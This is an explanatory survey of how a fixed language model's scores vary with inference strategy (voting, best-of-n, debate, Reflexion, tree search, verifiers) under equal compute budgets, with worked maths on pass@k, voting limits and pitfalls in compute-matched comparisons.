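# How much a language model's performance varies with inference strategy at a fixed compute budget

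## What remains open once the model and the budget are fixed

Training sets a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict text. Running the trained model on a task is called inference, and it takes further computation. Even when the weights and the amount of computation per task are fixed, the model can get quite different scores depending on how that computation is used. The same budget can cover one long answer, fifty short ones with a vote at the end, a search that drops bad beginnings early, or a draft and several revisions.

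### How a model writes, and why two runs differ

A model does not produce an answer in one piece. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a normalising step turns these numbers into probabilities. The software running the model then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer y with tokens y₁ to y_T is therefore a product:

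p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but there are different ways to choose among them. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This may not produce the most probable answer, because a likely first token can have only unlikely continuations. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It is commonly adjusted with a temperature τ, which divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature near 0 gives greedy decoding (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and higher temperatures make the token probabilities more equal.

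With sampling, two runs on the same prompt soon diverge. If one proof opens with "Suppose not" and another with "By induction", every later token depends on different preceding text. Even greedy decoding may not produce the same output twice. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that numerical precision, or the way a server groups requests into batches, can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the difference then affects the rest of the reasoning.

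Because a model solves a given problem only with some probability, how the compute budget is used matters. If the probability is 30% per attempt, ten independent attempts have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one correct answer. Identifying a correct answer among the ten is a separate and difficult problem.

### Compute and budget

Inference compute is the computation spent running a trained model on a task. Welleck and colleagues list tokens generated, total computation, and running time as ways to measure it. Tokens are the usual unit, partly because providers charge by the token. For a single model, the number of tokens tracks computation fairly well, though a token late in a long text takes more computation than an early one because the model has more preceding text to process.

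The budget, or cap, is the most inference compute a system may spend on one task. Hariri and colleagues express this as a sequence of operations whose total compute must not exceed B. An operation can be generating a token, extending a partial answer, calling a checker or making the final selection. What counts toward the total is a matter of convention. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test but not the tokens of a second model that grades its answers.

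### Strategies

An inference strategy is any procedure for choosing what to prompt the fixed model with, how many times to run it, and how to turn its outputs into an answer.

A strategy can change the input by rewording the question or by adding worked examples or retrieved documents to the prompt. In *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2025) count such additions as a way of using compute, since a longer prompt takes more computation to process. An instruction to reason step by step also changes the input, but most of the computation it adds goes to generating the output, because it leads the model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the answer.

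A strategy can change the number and length of attempts. Hariri and colleagues distinguish extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers, and branching over unfinished ones. These methods recover from mistakes differently. If a single line of reasoning starts from a misconception, the model has to correct it partway through. Sampling gives each attempt a fresh start but spends compute on finishing every wrong answer. Branching can abandon a bad beginning before using much compute on it, but it may also cut off the only branch that would have led to the solution.

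A strategy that generates several candidate answers must choose among them. It can use a rule such as a vote, or a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks an answer (a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model or the model itself). A strategy can also change the scaffold, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and determines when to stop.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes most inference strategies in terms of a proposer, the distribution that candidate answers are drawn from, and a verifier, which chooses or combines them. A strategy can improve the proposer by changing the prompt, for instance by adding the model's earlier attempt, or it can make better use of the verifier. Scaffolds fit this scheme less well because a tool or a test run can give the model new information.

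Five methods come up often enough to need names:

- Best-of-n samples n complete answers and submits the one that a verifier scores highest.
- Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples n answers and submits the most frequent one.
- Tree search builds answers step by step, scores the unfinished ones and spends further compute on the promising branches.
- Self-refinement has the model criticise its own draft and rewrite it, usually for several rounds.
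- Debate has several copies of a model, or several models, answer the question, respond to one another's answers and then settle on a final one.

### The spread

Take a model M, a set of tasks D and a budget B. For a strategy s that stays within B, let P(s) be its average score, over the tasks in D and over the randomness of sampling. For a set S of such strategies, the spread is

spread(S) = max P(s) − min P(s), with s ranging over S.

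Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses to each of 120 competition mathematics questions from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with open weights, and applied different selection rules to the same stored responses. Submitting the most frequent answer scored 78.33%, submitting the response to which the model had assigned the highest total probability scored 77.50%, and submitting the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 65.83%. These scores differ by up to 12.5 points even though the generation compute is identical, and the three rules need only counts and probabilities that generation yields anyway.

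A single response from this model was correct 75.56% of the time on average. The worst of the three rules used 80 responses and scored almost ten points lower. At least one of the 80 responses was correct on 91.67% of the questions, so a perfect selector would have scored 13 points above the vote.

The lower end of a spread is nearly arbitrary, because adding a strategy that submits a blank page to S drops the minimum to zero. The spread is meaningful only if every strategy in S is one that a competent person might use. Even then, the upper end is usually more informative.

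Equal averages, moreover, do not make two strategies interchangeable. Suppose one solves the first of two tasks 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while another does the reverse. Both average 50%, and the spread between them is zero. Yet a rule that assigned each task to the right strategy would score 90%, and such a rule is itself a strategy. Snell and colleagues accordingly define the best use of a budget separately for each prompt. If θ stands for the settings of a method, N for the budget, q for the prompt and y*(q) for its correct answer, the best settings are

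θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of Pr[ y = y*(q) ], with y drawn from the method run with settings θ and budget N on q.

The formula includes the correct answer, so nobody can apply it directly to a new question. A usable rule has to estimate which settings suit the question, and making that estimate also uses compute. The choice seems to matter. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared well-known strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, generating more than thirty billion tokens, and found that no single strategy was best in every case.

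P(s) is an expectation, and an experiment only estimates it. On 120 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about four points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing strategies on the same questions removes part of that error, but the highest score among twenty strategies still tends to overstate P(s) for the strategy that achieved it.

### What a larger budget adds

If each strategy's score is plotted against its compute budget, the spread is the vertical distance between the curves at a single budget B, while the gain from a larger budget is the change in score along one curve. The two are easy to confuse when a new method scores higher but also uses ten times the tokens, because its improvement combines both.

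McFadyen and colleagues mostly measured the first effect. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with one shared scaffold and very large token allowances. On twelve problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, going from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average, with large differences between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. They counted a task as solved if any of a run's submissions was correct, so these scores can be higher than they would be if only the final answer counted.

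Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, show that a comparison of strategies must also give each one the same amount of outside information. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 8.3 points when the model got no feedback on its submissions, and 15.5 when it was told whether each one was correct. The additional seven points come from that feedback.

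More compute does not always help. In the experiment with 80 responses, selection by average log-probability got worse as the number of candidates grew. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), which compares voting and self-reflection at several reasoning lengths, concludes that lengthening the reasoning alone may not be the best use of compute. The spread in performance between strategies also depends on the budget. If B covers only one short answer, best-of-n can sample only one candidate, and little can vary except the prompt. A larger budget allows more strategies, so performance can vary more in both directions.

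AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plain-language account of this line of work, treats capability as a curve over the budget, and a score still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. A binding cap at B would remove the doubt about what the model could do with more compute, but a different strategy might still score higher within B.

### Three maxima

"The best this model can do within B" can mean three things. It can mean the maximum of P over the strategies that someone has tried on this model, with these tasks and this budget; call this the best known score. It can mean the maximum over all strategies known today, whether or not anyone has run them here. Or it can mean the maximum over all possible strategies, including those that nobody has thought of. Each set contains the one before, so

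max over tried ≤ max over known ≤ max over possible.

Experiments measure only the best score found so far. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods and present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can get out of a model, leaving many published techniques untried. Measuring the maximum over known strategies would require running every one of them on the same model, across its settings and in combination with the others. The result would also go out of date as new methods were published, even with M, D and B fixed. The maximum over all possible strategies does not change with time, but no finite series of trials can establish it.

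Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because no principled method shows that elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, has reached its optimum. They count further training among the things that could raise a score, which fixed weights rule out, but their conclusion still applies because new scaffolds and new ways of interacting with the model could also raise it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) similarly argues that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the attempt to elicit it.

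The maximum over possible strategies must also be limited to a defined class. Otherwise, it includes a scaffold that contains the answers to every task in D, or a conventional solver that never calls the model, and the maximum reflects the software rather than the model. Any claim of an upper bound must therefore specify which strategies it covers, what they may contain, and what counts against their compute budget.

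Two questions remain open. The first is empirical and asks how much performance varies among serious strategies when their compute is truly equal. The second is whether capping a model's compute limits what it can do. Someone who sets a cap for that purpose needs to know the maximum performance over all possible strategies, or at least an upper bound on it, but knows only the best score found so far.

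## What makes a comparison of strategies compute-matched

Papers that introduce an inference strategy often compare it with a single answer from the same model, so the gain they report combines the effect of the method with the effect of extra compute. In a compute-matched comparison, every strategy has the same total compute budget, and all the compute it uses counts toward that budget.

Matching compute exactly is hard, since a debate or a search rarely ends at a set number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues that it is enough to know which strategy used more. A higher score establishes a gain only if the baseline used at least as much compute as the new strategy. A gain is ruled out if a baseline used no more compute and scored at least as well. If the baseline used less compute and scored lower, the question remains open, as it does in a good deal of the older literature.

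### Voting against debate and Reflexion

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) tested seven strategies, taking into account how much compute each used. It drew 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), TheoremQA (university-level theorems), CSQA (common sense) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date.

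Each strategy could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. The baseline, majority voting, used 20 independent chain-of-thought samples. Multi-agent debate used 18 queries, from six agents over three rounds. In Reflexion, the model attempts the question, an evaluator judges the attempt, and the model writes a reflection on what went wrong before trying again. Ten attempts and nine reflections came to 19 queries.

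Those query counts are nearly equal, but the amounts of compute are not. Suppose every answer in the debate is 500 tokens long, and ignore the tokens in the question. Six agents writing three answers each produce 9,000 tokens. But before the second and third rounds, each agent also reads all six answers from the previous round, which adds 3,000 input tokens per agent per round.

- Written: 6 × 3 × 500 = 9,000 tokens
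- Read: 2 × 6 × 3,000 = 36,000 tokens
- Total: 45,000 tokens

A debate that takes eighteen queries uses about 45,000 tokens, while eighteen independent samples use 9,000. With as many tokens as the debate, a vote could use ninety samples.

The details of the protocol change the total. It falls to 39,000 tokens if agents read only their five peers, and rises to 63,000 if they reread the whole discussion each round. For the peers-only version, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of independent samples that cost as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

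k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

The variable r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, including the prompt. With a 100-token question, r is 5/6 and the debate uses as much compute as 68 samples. The reading term grows with the square of the number of agents, so adding agents quickly increases the compute a debate uses.

Comparing strategies by price gives a different ratio, because providers often charge less for tokens read than for tokens written. At the August 2023 GPT-4 prices that Wang and colleagues list, $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, the 45,000-token debate costs $1.62 and the eighteen samples cost $0.54. The debate therefore equals 18 samples by queries, 54 by price and 90 by tokens. It also takes longer, since the samples can all run at once while each round of debate must wait for the previous one.

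The unit used to measure compute can reverse a result. Wang and colleagues built a strategy that put several answers into each query. It appeared to beat voting when they plotted scores against the number of queries, but never when they plotted them against the number of tokens.

On four of the five datasets, voting regularly beat both debate and Reflexion at equal budgets, and on HotpotQA it did about as well. Reflexion scored lowest of the three throughout. The study also tested three strategies that mainly change the prompt: Plan and Solve, which asks for a plan first; Least to Most, which breaks the question into smaller ones; and Progressive Hints, which feeds earlier answers back as hints. Voting over ordinary chain-of-thought answers usually beat them, although Plan and Solve combined with voting did better on HotpotQA. Results for debate and Reflexion were similar with other models,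 including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. For some models and datasets, a different prompt scored higher than the standard one.

Wang and colleagues found that tree of thoughts, which searches over partial solutions, outperformed the other strategies on 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic on four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, its top-ranked answer was right on 74% of the puzzles, compared with 17% for a vote over 100 samples. The other strategies' accuracy levelled off so early that a larger budget would not have closed the gap.

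The paper reports that tree of thoughts fell well behind plain sampling with GPT-3.5, but its figures support this on only one measure. Tree of thoughts produced at least one correct candidate on 35% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for 100 plain samples. When only the top-ranked answer counted, tree of thoughts led by 25% to 4%. The first measure is reasonable here because simple arithmetic can check a solution to this puzzle. On a task with no such check, the same data would favour tree of thoughts.

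### Why extra rounds of debate added little

The first round of a six-agent debate is identical to six independent samples, so the two curves coincide up to that point. The debate curve then flattens, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. They found that the entropy of the agents' answers, which is high when the answers vary and zero when they all agree, fell from round to round. A vote works well when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones match. Once agents have read each other's work, one agent's mistake can spread to the rest, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

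Falling entropy alone does not prove harm, because agents that converge on the correct answer also become less diverse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi provides more direct evidence by having five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. After three rounds, all five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

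A simple model from the same paper shows when discussion lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents is right, the expected change in that fraction is

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p > a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, debate helps on questions that agents get right less than two thirds of the time and hurts on easier ones. The model treats a and b as constants. Real agents probably respond to how many of their peers disagree with them, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

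### Compute-matched studies since 2025

Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought, might have changed these results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs under the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. It tested Qwen3-30B, a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model and two Gemini 2.5 models on two sets of multi-step factual questions. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and debate, the best multi-agent design, averaged 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single agent led the best multi-agent design by 0.3 points. The cap did not cover prompts, so it excluded the tokens agents processed when reading one another's messages. Counting those tokens would have put the multi-agent designs at a greater disadvantage.

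Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents compute from C. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages cannot hold more information about the answer than the context they came from. This is a statement about an ideal reader, and real models use long or noisy contexts imperfectly. When the experimenters replaced 70% of the context tokens with random ones, a team that worked in sequence overtook the single agent. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, a model with limited computation can also gain from processing the same information again, and debate is one way of doing so. The theory therefore cannot settle whether debate or voting is better at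 equal cost.

His own experiment on MMLU-Pro showed no clear difference between debate and voting either. Debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored about 58% using 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate.

Agents have more reason to communicate when they hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task in which five agents each saw only some of the facts about four candidates, and the facts they all saw pointed to the wrong candidate. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, against an estimated 10.9% for voting with the same number of tokens. But a single call that received all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. Debate scored 24.8% when messages from unrelated questions replaced the real ones, though it used more tokens, so the content of the messages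 probably did not cause debate's advantage over voting.

Most practical multi-agent systems give their agents different roles, and some software now designs the team automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six such systems on mathematics, science, coding and web-research tasks, with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vote over five samples usually scored higher, and the automated systems cost up to ten times as much. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain from the more elaborate designs on a set of very hard mathematics questions.

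*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), however, found that multi-agent methods can score higher than voting. It tested 34 configurations with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using up to twenty times the compute of one chain-of-thought answer. The best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0%, and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer and further layers of copies combine the answers into new ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found mixture-of-agents 7.2 points below voting on the same benchmark, with the 8B model from the same family.

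Model size is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Wunderlich and colleagues report that their trend also holds for the 8B model. The prompts, configurations and units of compute also differ. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time, including the time to move the model's weights from memory. A processor can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one, so reading adds less to running time than to a token count. Measuring running time therefore favours methods whose agents read a lot. Either unit is reasonable, but a claim of equal compute means little without a stated unit.

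### Where comparisons go wrong

A comparison of strategies may leave some of their compute uncounted. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) generated answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. Their token count includes only the text the smaller model wrote, although their separate measurements of waiting time do include scoring. Leaving out scoring can omit most of a strategy's cost. When Wang and colleagues ran tree of thoughts with GPT-4 as both proposer and evaluator, 100 puzzles cost $159.87 and accuracy was 76%. Replacing only the evaluator with GPT-3.5 cut the cost to $33.53 and accuracy to 72%, so evaluation had accounted for roughly four fifths of the original cost.

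Methods that choose a strategy by difficulty also use hidden compute. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty either from the correct answers or from heavy sampling, and they left that sampling out of the budget.

Compute is also harder to match when a strategy relies on a trained helper. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede that existing forms of debate fail to beat strong voting baselines at equal compute. They then train a small model by reinforcement learning to decide which answers each agent should read, and claim to be the first to beat voting on every benchmark. They report compute relative to one full debate, which leaves out the debates needed for training. That training compute would be negligible if spread over millions of questions, but not over a test of 100. The helper has also learned from practice questions that the vote never used.

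Tools can also confuse the comparison, because they do some of the work instead of the model. Jwalapuram and colleagues built an expert-designed team of agents for a synthetic financial task and used ordinary Python code to coordinate the agents and make the final comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a score of 96.5% for this team, against 57.0% for a five-sample vote. The result shows that good engineering helps, but a fair test of the agents' collaboration would give the same code to a single agent.

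Finding the strategy also takes compute. An automated designer may test many arrangements on validation questions before selecting one, and Jwalapuram and colleagues include that search in the compute they count. When many designs are tested, the best score can be partly due to chance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing among 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage, and an analysis that ignored the search still certified a gain 24.6% of the time.

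Weak baselines account for many of the reported gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons that included a sampled baseline and in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer. In 53 of them, the system's advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer averaged 67.0%, debate 71.5%, and a vote over the debaters' own first-round answers 74.7%. The vote required no generation beyond what the debate had already done. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the overall proportion is weak evidence about the field at large, but this caveat does not apply to the Choi result.

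A baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it. A method from Ke and colleagues beat the baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a method's inventors have an incentive to tune it more carefully than its competitors.

Tuning a method on the test questions also inflates its score. Wunderlich and colleagues choose each method's best configuration using the same 1,000 questions they score it on. A vote has one setting, the number of samples, while debate and mixture-of-agents each have two, which gives them more chances to include a configuration that scores well by luck. This could account for part of their leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points. Choosing the settings on one half of the questions and scoring them on the other would remove the bias.

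Oracle selection gives a strategy access to the correct answers, whether or not this is disclosed. Reflexion is the standard example. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle identified correct attempts so that it could stop there. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the oracle. GPT-4 recognised 99.2% of the correct answers on GSM8K but only 15.6% of the incorrect ones, and on HotpotQA it caught 2.9% of the errors. An evaluator that approves nearly every answer is no use for deciding when to try again. A test with an oracle can still be fair if the baseline gets the same oracle, which for repeated sampling means counting a question as solved when any sample is correct.

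Results at a single budget can mislead because the better strategy may change with the budget. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0% under a cap of 100 thinking tokens, but at 500 tokens the single agent led 39.0% to 38.0%. A paper that tested only the smaller cap could have reported an eight-point advantage for debate, even though the models had too few tokens to reason at all.

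Strategies with the same token cap may not use the same number of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder of the two datasets, debate led the plain single agent by three to five points at every cap from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of a single Gemini call levelled off far below the cap, while several calls together produced more. Much of debate's apparent advantage came from this longer reasoning. When they prompted the single agent to analyse the question at greater length, its score at 5,000 tokens rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate.

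A token limit can also cause long answers to be scored as wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a 14B DeepSeek-R1 model on MMLU-Pro, and 57 of 800 calls reached the cap of 8,192 tokens and were scored as incorrect. A strategy that relies on one long attempt gets the question wrong if that attempt is truncated, while voting can still reach the right answer from the other attempts. Comparisons should therefore report the share of truncated answers alongside each strategy's score.

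The remaining problem is noise. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, Ye and colleagues report 66.33% for their method and 66.17% for the best vote, but each score has a standard error of nearly five points. The vote also used only 79% as much compute as a full debate, while their method used 99%, so even a reliable lead of that size would not have shown a gain at equal compute. Their result on hard MATH problems is stronger, at 68.17% against 64.00% for a vote that used more compute. In the audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, only 15 of the 53 wins that disappeared had been larger than about two standard errors, so noise could account for most of them without any difference in compute.

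### Reading a claimed gain

- What is the unit of cost, and does the total include reading, verifiers, tools, training and the search for the method?
- Did the baseline use at least as much as the new strategy, in tokens actually spent?
- Is there a majority vote at the same cost, with a comparable effort at tuning?
- Did the authors choose the settings on questions outside the test set?
- Could the system have selected the same answer without the answer key?
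- Does the lead hold at several budgets, and how many answers did the length limit cut off?
- Is the lead larger than the variation between runs and between samples of questions?

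## Sampling many answers and selecting one

Majority voting and best-of-n can work from the same n answers and differ only in which one they submit. Switching between them can change the score by more than switching between majority voting and debate.

### Coverage

Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

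pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

No method that picks one of the k answers can do better than this, because it can only pick a correct answer if the model wrote one. In the formula, p does not depend on k, but under a fixed token budget a larger k means shorter attempts, which may lower p.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated coverage by drawing N samples per problem, with N at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample:

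pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

With 2 correct samples out of 20, this gives a pass@5 of 44.7%. Putting p = 2/20 into the first formula instead gives 41.0%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

Brown and colleagues tested models that are now out of date, but their study showed how far coverage can rise with more samples. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The researchers also read 105 chains of thought behind correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged over 90% of them sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. But sampling did not help the small Pythia models with competitive programming,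 where they solved no problems in 10,000 attempts.

The formula for pass@k holds for one problem at a time. Applying it to a benchmark's average success rate overstates coverage, because problems differ in difficulty. If p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, the average is 0.3, but coverage can never exceed 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from the MATH data that Brown and colleagues released. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time, which would imply 96% coverage with ten samples if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

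Hard problems also determine how coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, grows with the number of samples k. On a single problem, the chance that no sample is correct falls exponentially with k. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if success rates across problems follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), the share of unsolved problems falls only as a power of k. This explains why coverage can keep rising slowly over thousands of samples.

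### One set of samples, several scores

Take a problem with p = 0.3 and draw ten samples. The table gives the probability of submitting a correct answer under different selectors.

| Selector | Probability of a correct submission |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 97% |
| Vote, when every wrong sample gives a different answer | 86% |
| Random pick | 30% |
| Vote, when all wrong samples give the same answer | 10% |

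Generating the ten samples takes the same number of tokens in every row. The perfect checker succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct, so its score is pass@10. Picking one of the ten at random is, on average, no more accurate than generating a single sample.

The vote's accuracy depends on whether the wrong samples agree with each other. If they all agree, the correct answer needs at least six of the ten votes to win outright, which happens 4.7% of the time. Another 10.3% of the time the vote is tied five to five and decided by a coin toss, so the correct answer wins about 10% of the time in total. If the wrong samples all differ, two correct samples are enough to win, and at least two are correct 85% of the time. When only one is correct, all ten answers are tied, and random tie-breaking adds about another percentage point.

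A record of which samples were right and wrong is not enough to calculate what a vote would have scored. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) derives the range of voting scores that are possible given such a record. It finds that, on one benchmark, also knowing how many samples gave no answer and how many options each question had narrows this range by more than half.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, hoping that correct lines of reasoning would agree on an answer more often than wrong ones. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples and 56.5% with a single greedy answer. The vote used about forty times as much generation, so the comparison does not hold compute fixed.

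They also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole response, which gave 59.9%, or 74.1% when that probability was corrected for length. Ranking answers by their average length-corrected probability gave only 22.1%. Averaging doesn't account for how often an answer appears, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears thirty times.

### Why a vote returns the most frequent answer

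*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if one answer to a question is more probable than any other, it eventually gets the most votes and keeps its lead as the number of samples grows. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which the share of samples giving each answer approaches that answer's probability.

A slightly longer argument shows how many samples it takes. Compare a* with a single rival. Count each sample as +1 if it gives a*, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average count should be at least γ, and the rival can tie or win only if the actual average is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to e^(−nγ²/2). If there are m possible answers, adding up the m − 1 rivals gives

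Pr[the vote returns a*] ≥ 1 − (m − 1) · e^(−nγ²/2),

a bound that *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states for voting over sampled answers. In the example where all wrong samples agree, m = 2 and γ = 0.4, so 58 samples are enough to make the vote at least 99% certain to return the wrong answer. If five answers are possible and the lead is only 0.05, the bound requires about 4,800 samples for the same certainty.

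With enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, a*, whether or not it is correct. The vote's score on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which a* is correct. The score stalls while coverage rises because a rare correct answer counts toward coverage the first time it appears, but doesn't change the vote's result unless it becomes the most common answer.

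Adding votes can lower the score on a set of questions of mixed difficulty. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. One sample scores 65%, and a majority vote over five samples scores 69%. With more votes, accuracy approaches 100% on the easy half and zero on the hard half, so the overall score falls toward 50%. According to *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that a mix of difficulties can produce such reversals. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to cases where the score changes direction many times.

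*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. Choosing the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, would have scored 14 to 17 points above a single sample, but this overstates the gain because the same data were used to choose the number of votes and to compute the score. Agreement among the samples did not reveal which questions were safe to vote on, and neither did entropy or the probability margin of the answer token.

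### What an imperfect checker can achieve

A checker that accepts or rejects each answer can find a correct one even when correct answers are rare. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random accepted answer. If a sample is correct with probability p, the probability that it is both correct and accepted is a = τp, and the probability that it is accepted is s = τp + f(1 − p).

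The system submits something unless the checker rejects all n samples, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n. Each accepted answer is correct with probability a/s. Hence, as Iyengar proves,

accuracy = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^n].

With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34. Accuracy is 27% with one sample, 69% with five and 78% with ten. It cannot exceed a/s, or 79.4%, however many samples are drawn, because more samples make the checker more likely to accept something without making an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

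With one sample, using this checker is worse than using none (27% instead of 30%), because it rejects some correct answers and leaves nothing to submit. Iyengar found the same effect with a real verifier on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues. When an agent made one attempt per issue, filtering the attempts cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The limit is easier to understand as odds. Before checking, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p, here 3 to 7. If the checker accepts the answer, the odds are multiplied by τ/f, here 9, which gives 27 to 7. A harder problem starts with worse odds, so the same checker has a lower limit, such as 22% at p = 0.03. To raise the limit to 99% at p = 0.3, the checker would have to accept fewer than 0.4% of wrong answers.

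A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so f = 0 and the limit is 100%, provided the checker accepts at least some correct answers. Unit tests are less reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker and much larger test suites to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, whatever its budget.

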